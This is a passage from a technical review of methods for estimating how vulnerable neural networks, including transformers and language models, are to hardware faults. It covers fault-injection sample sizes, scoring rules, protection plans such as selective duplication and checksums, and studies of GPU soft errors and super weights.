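Xue and colleagues protect the vulnerable parts with algorithm-based fault tolerance, which adds checksums to matrix calculations so that the chip can detect and correct errors. They apply it more strictly where predicted vulnerability is high and less strictly elsewhere. This reduced the extra arithmetic by an average of 42.12% compared with protecting a fixed set of layers, with no loss of reliability according to the paper. The reduction ranged from 4% to 82%, depending on the network, the data and the number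 of faults. Compared with protecting everything, the average reduction was 59.19%.

These percentages evidently leave out the predictor's arithmetic. For LeNet, the predictor needs about 88,500 multiply-and-add operations per image, while protecting the entire network against a single fault takes only about 47,700 extra operations. In the measured running times, which do include the predictor, the time spent on protection fell by 26% to 57% compared with protecting everything, but the total time fell by only 3% to 6%. Xue and colleagues don't report a similar timing comparison with fixed protection.

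Collecting the training labels took from two minutes for AlexNet on a small set of aerial images to about six hours for ViT-B, a vision transformer, on ImageNet. Training took up to 88 seconds per pass through the data, or nearly five hours for the 200 passes the paper gives for its models.

### Transfer to other networks and faults

None of these studies reports applying a fitted predictor to a different network. The features that Zhang and colleagues use exist in any network, so their forest could in principle be reused. But with the same sample size, R-squared was 0.82 for ResNet-18 in floating point and 0.18 in 8-bit integers, which suggests that the number format changes what the forest has to learn. The forest of Traiola and colleagues is even less likely to transfer because it uses the index of each feature map, and feature map 12 in one network does not correspond to feature map 12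 in another, or even in the same network retrained from a new random start.

The noise model's rule for adding variances is general, but each layer's relative error and the accuracy curve have to be measured again. Borrowed measurements can be misleading. Huang and colleagues cite one earlier study that found accuracy drops sharply at one flipped bit in ten million, and another that found it starts to drop only above one in 100,000. They attribute the difference mainly to how the networks stored their numbers.

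Xue and colleagues evaluate AlexNet on two data sets but collect separate training labels for each. Training on many networks at once might produce a more general predictor. One precedent is *GLAIVE*, a graph-based model that predicts which instructions in ordinary programs are vulnerable. It was trained on a set of benchmark programs and also worked on programs outside that set.

Transfer to real hardware faults is just as uncertain, because all three designs learn from bit flips in software. *Thinking Inside the Box*, a radiation study of Google's TPU accelerators, found that real faults corrupt rectangular regions of a layer's output instead of single values, and that faults spread along different paths for different inputs, especially in networks that use attention. The second finding supports predicting vulnerability for each image. A software injector tuned to these patterns predicted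 failure rates to within a factor of 1.7, on average, of those measured in the radiation beam.

A predictor could learn from such realistic faults without any change to its design. For systolic arrays, the injector built by Tonetto and colleagues is nearly as fast as software injection, so the better training labels would take very little extra time to produce.

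## Checking an estimate against fault injection

To check an estimate of fault sensitivity, an engineer injects faults into the same network and compares the measured effects with the calculated ones. Injecting every fault is feasible only for small networks, so the measurements usually come from a random sample of faults and have sampling error. The agreement also depends on the scoring rule, and two reasonable rules can favour different estimates.

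### How many injections a reference needs

Suppose a network has $N$ possible faults, of which a fraction $p$ would change the prediction. An engineer who injects $n$ of them at random will measure a fraction close to $p$ but rarely equal to it. To keep the difference within a margin $e$, the number of injections has to be

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + e^2\,\dfrac{N-1}{t^2\,p(1-p)}}$$

Here $t$ depends on the desired confidence. It is 1.96 for 95% confidence, which means that about 95 out of 100 such samples would fall within the margin, and 2.58 for 99%. Nobody knows $p$ before the experiment, so researchers often set it to 0.5, which gives the largest possible $n$. (Ahmadilivani and colleagues print $p(p-1)$ in place of $p(1-p)$, which would make $n$ negative.)

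VGG-11's convolution weights have 295 million possible single-bit faults. Sampling them with a margin of error of 1 percentage point at 95% confidence requires about 9,600 runs. At a millisecond per run, the sample takes about ten seconds on one image, while injecting every fault would take 82 hours. The number of runs hardly depends on the size of the network, and would still be about 9,600 with ten times as many possible faults.

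A margin of 1 percentage point is coarse if the true rate is close to 1%. In *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues used two networks for which they had injected every possible stuck bit in the weights. The injections took 37 days for ResNet-20 and 54 days for MobileNetV2, and showed true failure rates of 1.16% and 1.11%, respectively. With a margin of 1 point, an estimate of 1.16% covers a range from 0.16% to 2.16%.

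The planned margin is a worst case, though, because it assumes a $p$ of 0.5. If the rate measured over 9,600 runs is 1.16%, the formula gives a margin of only 0.21 points. The margins reported in *ESupNNet* (2026), which trains a network on injection results to detect errors, make the same assumption. The largest, for the biases of ResNet-50, is just under 2 points, but would be about 0.4 if the true rate were 1%. A 1-point margin is a bigger problem when a method stops injecting as soon as it reaches that margin, or when a paper accepts an error of 1 point as good enough, as *DeepVigor+* does.

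Ruospo and colleagues use the measured rate to avoid unnecessary injections. They start with a small sample, calculate the margin of error from its rate, and use that rate to plan the next round. In one test on ResNet-20, 670 injections gave a rate of 1.32% with a margin of 1.14 percentage points, and another 206 brought the margin below 1 point. The table shows how quickly the number of injections grows as the margin shrinks at 99% confidence.

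| Margin | ResNet-20, single sample with p = 0.5 | ResNet-20, repeated rounds | MobileNetV2, repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16,625 | 980 | 908 |
| 0.1 points | 1,517,100 | 69,959 | 70,714 |
| 0.01 points | 15,567,517 | 5,255,416 | 6,931,371 |

A margin of 0.1 points is probably the most useful of the three for a network like this, since it determines the rate to within about a tenth of its value. The smallest margin requires injecting nearly a third of the 17.2 million possible faults in ResNet-20.

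### Separate samples for layers and bit positions

Sampling faults from the whole network gives poor estimates for individual layers. The first convolution layer of VGG-11 contains only 0.019% of the convolution weights, so a random sample of 9,600 faults will include about two from that layer and about 2,460 from each of the largest layers.

Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues demonstrated the problem with the same two networks in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* (2023). Of the 16,625 injections in the network-wide sample for ResNet-20, only 27 fell in the first layer. If 1% of that layer's faults were harmful, about three-quarters of samples of 27 would contain no harmful faults, making the layer look completely safe.

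The remedy is to apply the formula to each layer separately, or to each bit position within each layer. The total number of injections can then be very large, because each group needs thousands. The number needed also depends on the group's size. ResNet-20's first layer has only 27,648 possible faults, and a margin of error of 1 percentage point requires injecting 10,389 of them.

Data-aware sampling reduces the number of injections by replacing the conservative $p$ of 0.5 with a guess for each bit position. Ruospo and colleagues calculate how much flipping that bit changes the network's weights on average, then convert the result to a value of $p$ between 0 and 0.5. The lowest mantissa bits get a $p$ near zero and need few injections, while the top exponent bit gets 0.5 and needs a full sample.

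| Sampling plan for ResNet-20 | Injections | Share of all faults | Average margin for a layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample for the network | 16,625 | 0.1% | 1.57 points |
| One sample per layer | 307,650 | 1.79% | 0.19 points |
| One per layer and bit position, p = 0.5 | 4,885,760 | 28.45% | 0.06 points |
| One per layer and bit position, data-aware | 207,837 | 1.21% | 0.08 points |

Data-aware sampling needs fewer injections than the layer samples and is more precise, since it makes few injections in bits that almost never matter. But its planned margin is reliable only if its guesses for $p$ are accurate. If it assigns a $p$ of 1% to a bit position where 20% of the faults are harmful, it plans about 660 injections for a 1-point margin, but the real margin is 4 points. The exhaustive results rule out large errors of this kind for the two networks tested, but an engineer with a new network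 has no such results for comparison.

The choice of sampling plan can also affect which weak points a study finds. *A Fast Reliability Analysis of Image Segmentation Neural Networks Exploiting Statistical Fault Injections* (Gavarini, Ruospo and Sanchez, 2023) compared several plans on U-Net, a network that labels every pixel of an image. Random injection and a badly designed statistical sample both missed some of the network's critical aspects. A properly designed sample measured the criticality of each layer and bit position to within 1 point using 0.07% of the possible faults.

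### Sampling by value

Even within one layer and one bit position, the effect of a flip depends on the number stored. Suppose that flipping the top exponent bit of an activation changes the prediction if and only if the activation is between 0.1 and 2. If 40% of the activations are in that range, the failure rate is 40%, and measuring it to within 1 point at 99% confidence takes about 16,000 random injections. Dividing the activations into those inside and outside the range reduces this to a few injections per group, because every fault in a group has the same outcome. The fault-free runs already show what share of the activations is in each group.

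*TreeFI*, published in September 2026, automates this division. For each layer and bit position, a regression tree splits the range of stored values wherever the size of the change caused by a flip differs markedly. Each interval $k$ then gets a risk score $r_k$ between 0 and 1, based on the average size of the change. With $W_k$ as the share of values in the interval, the number of injections is

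$$n_k \propto W_k\sqrt{r_k(1-r_k)}$$

Common intervals with uncertain outcomes therefore get the most injections. The method multiplies the failure rate measured in each interval by $W_k$ and sums the results to get the failure rate for the bit position.

Bires, Traiola and colleagues injected all 9.4 million activation faults in ResNet8, a small image classifier, as a reference for checking their sampling method. The method needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, compared with 740,354 injections and just over seven hours for data-aware sampling. Its average error was lower in the most vulnerable layers and bit positions. For faults in the same network's weights, it needed 79,426 injections instead of 753,050. The saving is smaller because weights vary less than activations. On DeiT-Tiny, a vision transformer, the method covered all the activations in under seven hours, while data-aware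 sampling took 111 hours for the first three layers.

The gain in accuracy seems to come mainly from weighting the results by $W_k$. When the developers applied the same weights to the data-aware results for DeiT-Tiny, the two methods agreed. The reduction in injections depends on the risk scores, which are guesses, as they are in data-aware sampling. The first layer of DeiT-Tiny, for instance, received only 1,042 injections across all 32 bit positions, or about 33 each. That is enough for a 1-point margin only if outcomes within the intervals are highly predictable. On ResNet8, 60 of 88 risk-score settings, including the one the developers chose, kept every layer and bit position within 1 point of the reference. They had no exhaustive reference for the larger networks.

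When a fault injection campaign takes 28 minutes, calculating one failure rate per layer has to be very fast to justify its larger error compared with sampling. The case for calculation is stronger for individual feature maps and weights, since each would need its own sample.

### Four ways to score the same estimate

Researchers can compare the estimate with the fault-injection reference using four measures. Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between calculated and measured factors. Rank correlation compares only their order. The third measure is the share of the worst 10% of components in the reference that the estimate also places in its worst 10%. The fourth, coverage, is the share of harmful faults that an engineer would catch by protecting the components with the highest estimates.

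These scores can disagree. For example, ten feature maps of equal size might have vulnerability factors of 8% for map 1 and 1.8% down to 0.2%, in steps of 0.2 percentage points, for the other nine. Estimate A is exactly right for those nine but gives map 1 a factor of 0.1%. Estimate B is exactly right for map 1 but reverses the order of the other nine.

| Score | Estimate A | Estimate B |
|---|---|---|
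| Mean absolute error | 0.79 points | 0.80 points |
| Rank correlation | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| Worst 10% of maps found | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Coverage from protecting one map | 11% | 47% |

Estimates A and B have nearly the same absolute error, and A has a much better rank correlation. But B is better for choosing which maps to protect, whether the engineer can protect one map or nine. Rank correlation weights the order of nearly harmless maps as heavily as the order of dangerous ones, and networks have many nearly harmless maps.

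Absolute error is the right measure for a failure-rate calculation, provided that it is small relative to the true factors. However, an estimate can have a low absolute error for trivial reasons. ResNet-20 and MobileNetV2 differ greatly in size, but their failure rates are almost the same (1.16% and 1.11%), probably because both store their weights in 32-bit floating point. Each weight has 64 possible stuck-at faults, since each of its 32 bits can be stuck at 0 or 1. If the only harmful fault were the top exponent bit stuck at 1, the failure rate would be 1.56%. An estimate based only on the number format could therefore have come within half a percentage point of both measured rates.

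### Six scores against injection

In 2020, Mahmoud and colleagues made the most direct comparison between scores from fault injection and scores computed without it. Their HarDNN experiments covered 11 combinations of network and data set. They tested seven networks, from AlexNet to ResNet-50, on ImageNet, and also tested AlexNet and VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The researchers first removed every image that the fault-free network got wrong. They then used 80% of the remaining images to calculate the scores and the other 20% to build the reference by injecting faults. Because the two sets of images were different, quirks of particular images could not inflate a score's agreement with the reference. Each fault flipped a single bit in the 8-bit output of a neuron.

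Three of the six scores use only the activations in fault-free runs: the largest value in a feature map, the range of its values, and its average L2 norm (the square root of the sum of its squared activations). The other three, the loss gradient and the two versions of the noise gain, need a backward pass.

The researchers also scored the injections, both by counting changed predictions and by averaging the absolute change in the loss. The second method gets some information from every run. If a fault lowers the network's confidence in the right class from 99% to 60%, the prediction stays the same, but the loss rises by 0.5.

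Mahmoud and colleagues compare two rankings by drawing a curve for each. They go through the feature maps in ranked order and add up each map's share of the total vulnerability, as measured by injection on the test images. A good ranking puts the most vulnerable maps first, so its curve rises steeply. The distance between two rankings is the average vertical gap between their curves. In the example with ten maps, estimate B is at a distance of 0.14 from the true order and estimate A is at 0.37. By this measure, A is worse than a random order, which would average 0.26.

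The gradient was the most accurate of the six scores, with an average distance of 0.067 from the reference. An engineer who protected maps in gradient order would cover 6.7 percentage points less of the vulnerability than with the reference order, averaged over all cut-off points. The other five scores varied widely, though those that used a backward pass were generally more accurate.

Injection scored by change in loss had a distance of 0.004, and injection scored by changed predictions had a distance of 0.006. The reference order also came from injection scored by change in loss, with the same kind of fault, so 0.004 mainly measures how well the experiment repeats on new images. It does not show that injection is 17 times as accurate as the gradient. The gradient may also have a slight advantage over the other scores, because it describes changes in the same loss.

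Mahmoud and colleagues found that 30% of the feature maps accounted for 76% of the vulnerability on average. Based on that single point on the curve, a random order would be at a distance of roughly 0.23 or more. Ordering the maps by gradient therefore closes at least 70% of the gap between a random order and injection, without injecting any faults.

On ResNet-50, the gradient took 2.5 hours and injection 35.5 hours, with about 2,000 injections for each of 26,560 maps. Both figures need some context. Scoring by change in loss works with far fewer injections, and 256 per map gave almost the same curve for ResNet-50 as 2,048 did, at a distance below 0.002. This cuts the injection time to about 4.4 hours, less than twice the time for the gradient and much more accurate. (The paper calls the saving tenfold, but 2,048 divided by 256 is 8.)

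Computing the gradient on ResNet-50 took 2.5 hours, which seems unusually long. Finding the largest activation also took 2.5 hours, although it needs no backward pass, while the L2 norm took about a minute. On GoogLeNet, the gradient took about five minutes and fault injection took 8.2 hours. The gradient's speed advantage over injection may therefore be much larger on other networks than the ResNet-50 figures suggest.

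### Evidence from later work

No later study seems to repeat this comparison with the same scores and networks. The closest results, from FKeras and Zhang and colleagues, support using the gradient for low-precision weights but not for 32-bit floating-point weights. HarDNN flipped bits in 8-bit values, where the gradient should work best.

The finding that a minority of feature maps carries most of the vulnerability needs a separate check, because random variation can produce the same pattern. Suppose every map has a factor of exactly 1% and gets 100 injections. By chance, some maps will show no changed predictions and others three or four, so the "worst" 30% of maps will account for about 67% of the changed predictions. With 2,048 injections per map, that figure falls to about 38%, so chance is unlikely to explain the 76% unless the true factors were far below 1%.

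Vulnerability is also uneven in later work, but how uneven depends on the component and the number format. In a 2021 follow-up, Mahmoud and Hari again found it worthwhile to protect only the most vulnerable maps, but Traiola and colleagues had to protect about 72% of the parameters of a floating-point ResNet-18. The 76% figure is for errors in 8-bit neuron outputs and doesn't necessarily hold for floating-point weights.

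### From a ranking to a protection plan

HarDNN protects a feature map by duplicating its filter. The network computes the map twice, compares the copies, and drops one before the next layer. A mismatch reveals an error but not which copy is right, so the system has to respond by, for example, running the image again. The overhead is the share of the network's multiplications that it repeats.

To reach a target coverage, Mahmoud and colleagues take maps from the top of the ranking until their shares of the vulnerability add up to the target. In SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, covering 90% of the harmful errors required less than 30% more multiplications. Since only a tenth of the harmful errors remain, they describe this as a tenfold improvement in resilience. If the increase were exactly 30%, the protected computations would be on average about 21 times as likely to cause harm as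 the unprotected ones (90/30 divided by 10/70). Other networks gained less, but in all of them the percentage of extra computation was smaller than the percentage of harmful errors covered. The researchers chose the maps using the estimation images, and the coverage on the test images was close to their prediction.

Ranking maps by their vulnerability factor, without their size, gives the most coverage per unit of computation. HarDNN's vulnerability estimate multiplies this factor by the map's share of the multiplications, which is also the extra computation needed to duplicate the map. Dividing the estimate by that computation leaves only the vulnerability factor.

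Suppose one large map takes 8% of the multiplications and has a vulnerability factor of 1%, while four small maps take 2% each and have factors of 3%. Ranking by total vulnerability puts the large map first, because 8 × 1 is more than 2 × 3. But duplicating the four small maps adds the same number of multiplications as duplicating the large one, and covers three times as many harmful errors. Ranking by total vulnerability makes sense only if protecting a map adds the same overhead whatever its size.

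The number of multiplications is also an imperfect measure of running time. Mahmoud and Hari combined selective duplication with a second technique that inspects the network's output and reruns doubtful predictions. On ResNet-50, aiming for full coverage added 20.8% more multiplications but only 4.6% more time on a small graphics processor. Across the 8-bit networks they tested, the combination caught 99.78% of the errors on average.

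Engineers can also correct errors, not just detect them. *Cost-Effective Fault Tolerance for CNNs Using Parameter Vulnerability Based Hardening and Pruning* (2024) describes a method that duplicates the filters with the most vulnerable parameters and adds a layer that corrects their outputs. This protected networks nearly as well as computing everything three times, with much less overhead. Removing less useful filters first made the protected networks up to 24% faster.

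### Layer rankings in RAPID-DNN

*RAPID-DNN*, published in October 2026, uses a ranking of layers for a different purpose, to decide which of two accelerators should run each layer. Debnath, Guha and colleagues corrupt random values in one layer at a time, measure the average loss of accuracy, and mark the two or three most sensitive layers as critical. A search program then tries many assignments of layers to accelerators to find ones with low running time, low energy use and high accuracy under faults. When it tests an assignment, it injects faults into the critical layers more often.

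The table shows the most sensitive layer of each network and the final accuracy with 10% of the values corrupted. One version of the search had no reliability goal, the second had a reliability goal and treated all layers as equally sensitive, and the third had the same goal but used the measured ranking of layer sensitivity.

| Network | Most sensitive layer | Accuracy lost from faults in it | No reliability goal | Equal sensitivity | Measured ranking |
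|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | second convolution | 57.9 points | 13.5% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| SqueezeNet | first convolution | 31.5 points | 23.6% | 36.0% | 42.1% |
| ResNet-18 | first convolution | 39.3 points | 64.0% | 78.2% | 79.7% |
| VGG-16 | last fully connected | 18.3 points | 66.1% | 72.8% | 73.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | early 1 × 1 convolution | 20.4 points | 70.3% | 71.0% | 74.6% |

Early layers are often the most sensitive, but VGG-16 is an exception, so a layer's position alone would be an unreliable guide to its sensitivity. The reliability goal raised accuracy by an average of 9.8 points, but it also increased running time by 2.4% and energy use by 3.3%. The ranking contributed only 2.3 of those points. Some of this apparent benefit may be luck, because most of it came from SqueezeNet and MobileNetV2, the two networks for which the equal-sensitivity search's results varied most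 with its random starting point.

It is also unclear why moving a layer to the other accelerator should help. Debnath and colleagues describe a single fault model for both accelerators, which use the same 16-bit format, and they don't give either one a lower fault rate. If a layer suffers the same faults on both accelerators, moving it can't affect the network's accuracy. The layer rankings are meaningful without an explanation, but the 9.8-point gain is hard to interpret.

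### How a check can mislead

The RAPID-DNN experiments used the same 512 images for the ranking and the final test. A ranking can fit the particular images used to make it, for example if several of them have small margins that depend on the same layer, and it will then look better on those images than on new ones. HarDNN avoids this by using separate sets of images.

The images can also be unrepresentative. AlexNet classified 77.1% of the 512 images correctly, compared with 56.5% in the HarDNN paper's ImageNet results. That difference is far too large to be chance in a random sample of 512, so the images were probably easier than usual. Easier images tend to have larger margins, which makes a network look more robust. In *DEAR-CNN*, Bellarmino, Bosio and colleagues describe the choice of images as a significant challenge for injection studies, which typically run the entire test set.

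A second problem is that the estimate and the reference may use the same fault model. Close agreement then confirms the calculation but not that the model matches real faults. The comparisons between software and chips showed that a different fault model can change both the failure rates and the ranking of the networks.

The type of fault injected can also change how well a protection method appears to work. In *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*, two methods of limiting activations in ResNet-18 seemed to make almost no difference when bits were flipped in the weights, but they increased the share of critical errors when faults were injected into the processor's instructions. An estimate based on weight flips could match the first experiment perfectly and still lead an engineer to the wrong choice.

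HarDNN partly tests this problem by comparing bit flips in 8-bit values with random replacement of floating-point values. Mahmoud and colleagues concluded that each map's share of the total vulnerability hardly changed. The reported distances between the two sets of shares range from 0.000007 to 0.00008, but the shares themselves are also tiny because there are thousands of maps. If the distances are average differences between individual shares, as they appear to be, they amount to 3% of an average share for AlexNet and 31% for SqueezeNet. Both fault models also keep the error within the map's normal range of values, so the comparison doesn't cover the enormous errors possible in unprotected floating point.

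Two injection tools may disagree even if they nominally use the same fault model. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *MRFI* that such tools have no standard metrics and that many don't make clear how they convert the network to low-precision numbers, which can bias the results. A useful report of a check therefore includes the number format, the conversion method and the exact definition of a failure.

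Finally, the reference may contain too few changed predictions. Suppose two feature maps have true factors of 1% and 1.5%. With 256 injections each, we would expect about 2.6 and 3.8 changed predictions, and the measured order would be wrong about 30% of the time. With 2,048 injections each, it would be wrong about 8% of the time. Even a perfect estimate would therefore disagree with either reference on some pairs of feature maps, which would lower its rank correlation. Repeating the injections with new random faults and images, then comparing the two sets of results, shows how much agreement is possible.

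When no injection into a component changes a prediction, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if the component were certain to be safe. In a layer with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a first round of 670 injections has about an even chance of finding no harmful fault, and a method that stops when the margin is small enough would stop there. A safer rule is to divide 3 by the number of injections, which gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. For 670 injections, that limit is 0.45%.

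## Applying the estimates to transformers and language models

Researchers developed most of these estimates for convolutional networks, and DeepVigor+ still covers only that type. Language models and many newer image classifiers are transformers, in which errors spread differently. A language model also produces text instead of a single class, which makes harm from a fault harder to define.

### The path of an error through a transformer

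A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector of perhaps 4,096 numbers. The vector then goes through a long series of steps. Each step normalises a copy of the vector, calculates an update from the copy, and adds the update to the original:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(\text{norm}(x_l))$$

A transformer layer has two such steps. In the first, $f$ is attention, which brings in information from other tokens. In the second, $f$ is a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. After the last layer, an output layer turns the final vector into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

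The residual connection adds $x_l$ unchanged, so any error in $x_l$ passes into $x_{l+1}$. This path has no ReLU or pooling to remove the error, although later updates may happen to cancel it. Baek (2025) shows in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* that each step multiplies a small error by at most $1+\rho$, where $\rho$ is the largest factor by which the update magnifies a small change in $x_l$. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the error grows at most 2.6-fold in ten steps.

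The vector usually grows too, so a constant error matters less. An error of 1 is a tenth of a value of 10 but only a hundredth of a value of 100. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes, from a worst-case analysis of rounding errors, that a transformer's stability depends on both the size of its weights and the growth of this vector.

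### One huge value in a normalisation step

Many recent language models use RMSNorm, which divides each number in a vector by the root mean square of all the numbers. The older LayerNorm subtracts the average first. Both then multiply each number by a trained constant. Suppose these constants are all 1, the vector is (1, −1, 2, −2), and a fault changes the first number to 1,000.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
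|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct vector | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| After either normalisation | 0.63 | −0.63 | 1.26 | −1.26 |
| Faulty vector | 1,000 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| After RMSNorm | 2.00 | −0.002 | 0.004 | −0.004 |
| After LayerNorm | 1.73 | −0.579 | −0.572 | −0.581 |

Normalisation shrinks the error in the first number from 999 to less than 1.4. However, RMSNorm reduces the other three numbers almost to zero, and LayerNorm makes them almost identical, so the next calculation receives hardly any of the information they held. The residual connection still carries the 1,000, so the same thing happens in every later step. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, RMSNorm limits the faulty one to 64 but can reduce the other 4,095 almost to zero. Budzinskiy and colleagues compared the two functions for vectors with one massive outlier and found that neither is always less sensitive than the other to changes in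 its input.

A gradient gives a very poor estimate here. For RMSNorm, it predicts that the first output will rise by about 570, over 400 times the actual change, because once an error is large enough to dominate the vector, increasing it further has little effect.

### Attention and the next token

Attention gives each earlier token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. If a fault raises the third score to 100, nearly all the weight goes to the wrong token, but the output stays within the range of the values. Softmax doesn't limit errors in the values themselves, which are only multiplied by the token's weight. With the original weights, an error of 10 in the third token's value changes the output by 0.9, and an error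 of 10³⁰ changes it by about 9 × 10²⁸.

Models store the values, along with the keys they use to calculate the scores, in the KV cache. An error there can affect every later token. A wrong token has a similar effect, because the model reads it as part of the text from then on. If the model always picks the token with the highest logit, an error changes the token only when it reverses the order of the top two.

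In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) studied these paths by flipping bits in the activations and weights of three language models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters, using 13 tasks and about 3,000 GPU hours. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, activation faults during the first generated token lowered the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi model from 84.0% to 79.4%. The same faults during later tokens had no effect, because the first token already contained the answer. Faults in the KV cache lowered accuracy by at most 0.78 percentage points on a set of science questions. In Phi, accuracy was 82.5% with faults in layer 8 but 73.3% with faults in layer 9.

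Faults in the last three or four layers did the most damage. Huang and colleagues attribute this to self-correction, since an error in an early layer passes through many later calculations that can reduce it. Within the last layer, the most sensitive part was the down projection, the matrix that brings the feed-forward network's output back to the size of the main vector. They argue that this is due to its shape, because reducing the number of values concentrates the error. A simpler explanation is that the residual connection adds the down projection's output directly to the main vector, while an error earlier in the feed-forward network must first pass through an activation function and more weights.

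Huang and colleagues turned this finding into a simple structural rule, adding checksums only to matrix multiplications that keep or reduce the number of values. This recovered 80% to 90% of the accuracy lost to faults while covering about 31% of the multiplication work. They derived the rule from the same three models they tested it on, so a test on different models would be stronger evidence.

### Faults in GPU instructions

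In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the registers that GPU instructions read while a model was running. They did this to include the crashes and wrong memory addresses that software injection misses. They tested two sizes each of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, from 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters, on an NVIDIA A100. The main experiments took about 1,750 GPU hours. They counted a run as a failure if it crashed or if any output token changed.

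One fault caused a failure in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight faults in 85.6%. If each fault had an independent 21.7% chance of causing a failure, eight would do so in 85.9% of runs, so treating faults as independent seems to work well for this failure criterion.

Most of the failures were crashes. Flips in the lowest 13 bits of a register crashed about 17% of runs but changed the output in fewer than 1%. Only flips in bit 30, the top exponent bit of a 32-bit floating-point number, often changed the output without a crash, doing so in up to 24% of runs. Faults in integer instructions mostly caused crashes because these instructions calculate memory addresses. An estimate based on weights would therefore miss most of these failures.

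Chai and colleagues also measured how often a visible error in a component's output corrupted the model's output. The rate was less than 2% for normalisation and 3% to 6% for attention and the feed-forward network, and it reached 18% or more for the output layer. The higher rate for the output layer makes sense because errors there change the logits directly.

The results for individual layers are less clear. In the larger Llama model, the first layer was by far the most vulnerable, with an error rate near 30%, whereas Huang and colleagues found the last layers most sensitive. The two studies used different faults and failure criteria. Chai and colleagues also spread 5,000 injections over all the layers, or about 180 per layer in a 28-layer model, so some of the smaller peaks may be due to chance. Their findings on model size also conflict, because the larger GPT-2's components were less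 vulnerable than the smaller one's, but its error rate across layers was markedly higher.

Success rates differed greatly between tasks. With eight faults, some models still solved a school maths problem in about 60% of runs, while GPT-2's success rate on a passage of Wikipedia text fell below 10%. But each task consisted of a single problem or passage, and the maths problem was chosen because the model reliably solved it without faults. The results therefore don't show whether the difference came from the difficulty of the tasks or from the particular examples used.

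### Estimating vulnerability from instruction types

To avoid injecting faults into every kind of instruction, Chai and colleagues propose an approximation. They first measure the failure rate $v_i$ of the common instruction types by injection, with 500 runs per type. A rare type gets the average rate of the measured types in its group, such as the other integer instructions. The estimate for the whole model is

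$$V = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of executed instructions that belong to type $i$. If 70% of instructions have a failure rate of 15% and the rest have one of 40%, the model's rate is 22.5%. Using the lowest or highest rate in each group instead of the average gives a lower or upper limit.

The estimates were within 7% of the direct injection results for GPT-2, within 24% for most of the other models, and 29.3% off for the larger Qwen3. These are relative errors, so with a 24% error, a true rate of 20% could be estimated as almost 25%. The method tended to overestimate, but it broadly reproduced which models were more vulnerable.

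Chai and colleagues attribute the errors to dependencies between instructions, but these can't be the main cause. Each run has only one fault, so the formula is exact if the rates and shares are right, however the instructions interact. More likely causes are the borrowed rates for rare instruction types, random variation, and a mismatch between the formula's shares and how the injector picks instructions. The injector first picks a GPU program and then an instruction within it, which can oversample instructions in short programs.

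The approximation is a hybrid method, since its main inputs come from injection into the same model. It may save little computation, because measuring 12 instruction types takes 6,000 runs, and 6,000 ordinary random injections would already estimate a 20% failure rate to within about 1 percentage point. Reusing the rates for new models would save more. Chai and colleagues found that the rates of some common instructions, including floating-point addition, were fairly stable across models, but those of several others varied, and they did not test a model with rates borrowed from another.

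### Super weights

A few weights in a language model matter far more than all the others. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight of Llama-7B to zero. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.7 to 1,211. When they instead zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some larger than that one, accuracy fell only to 69.2%.

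Finding a super weight takes one fault-free run on any prompt. Yu and colleagues record the largest input and the largest output of the down projection in each layer. Output $j$ is the sum of every input $x_k$ times its weight $W_{jk}$, so if one input and one output of the same layer are both very large, the weight that connects them probably produced the large output. In Llama-7B, the spikes are at input 7003 and output 3968 of layer 2. They set that weight to zero and repeat the search until the spikes are gone. Most of the models had at most three super weights, and none had more than six.

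Residual connections then carry the output spike through the rest of the model at the same size and position. Sun et al. had already described such activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They can be 100,000 times larger than others and stay nearly constant whatever the input. A trained model relies on them, even though a new spike in the wrong place can be disastrous. Restoring the spike after removing the super weight recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy in Llama-7B, so the missing spike explains only part of the loss.

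Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, checked whether one prompt is enough to find super weights. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 text samples. Zeroing the weights that Yu and colleagues listed ruined the text predictions of all five models tested. In five other models, zeroing weights chosen by size alone had no measurable effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that super weights are not universal, but the result may only show that size is a poor way to find them.

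Related work looks for critical parts on a larger scale. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* links the sudden growth of token vectors to particular directions determined by a layer's weights. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* extends the search to models that use only some of their feed-forward networks, called experts, for each token, and finds that a very small number of experts are crucial.

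These scores are useful for deciding what to protect first, because protecting six weights adds almost no overhead, but they are little help in estimating the total harm from random faults. A random flip in a model with seven billion weights has about a one in seven billion chance of hitting a given super weight. Even then, it might do no harm, since Yu and colleagues found that moderately enlarging super weights slightly improved accuracy. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, ordinary weights have the same dangerous top exponent bit as in 32-bit floating point. The model has billions of these bits, and searching for spikes in fault-free runs does not find them.

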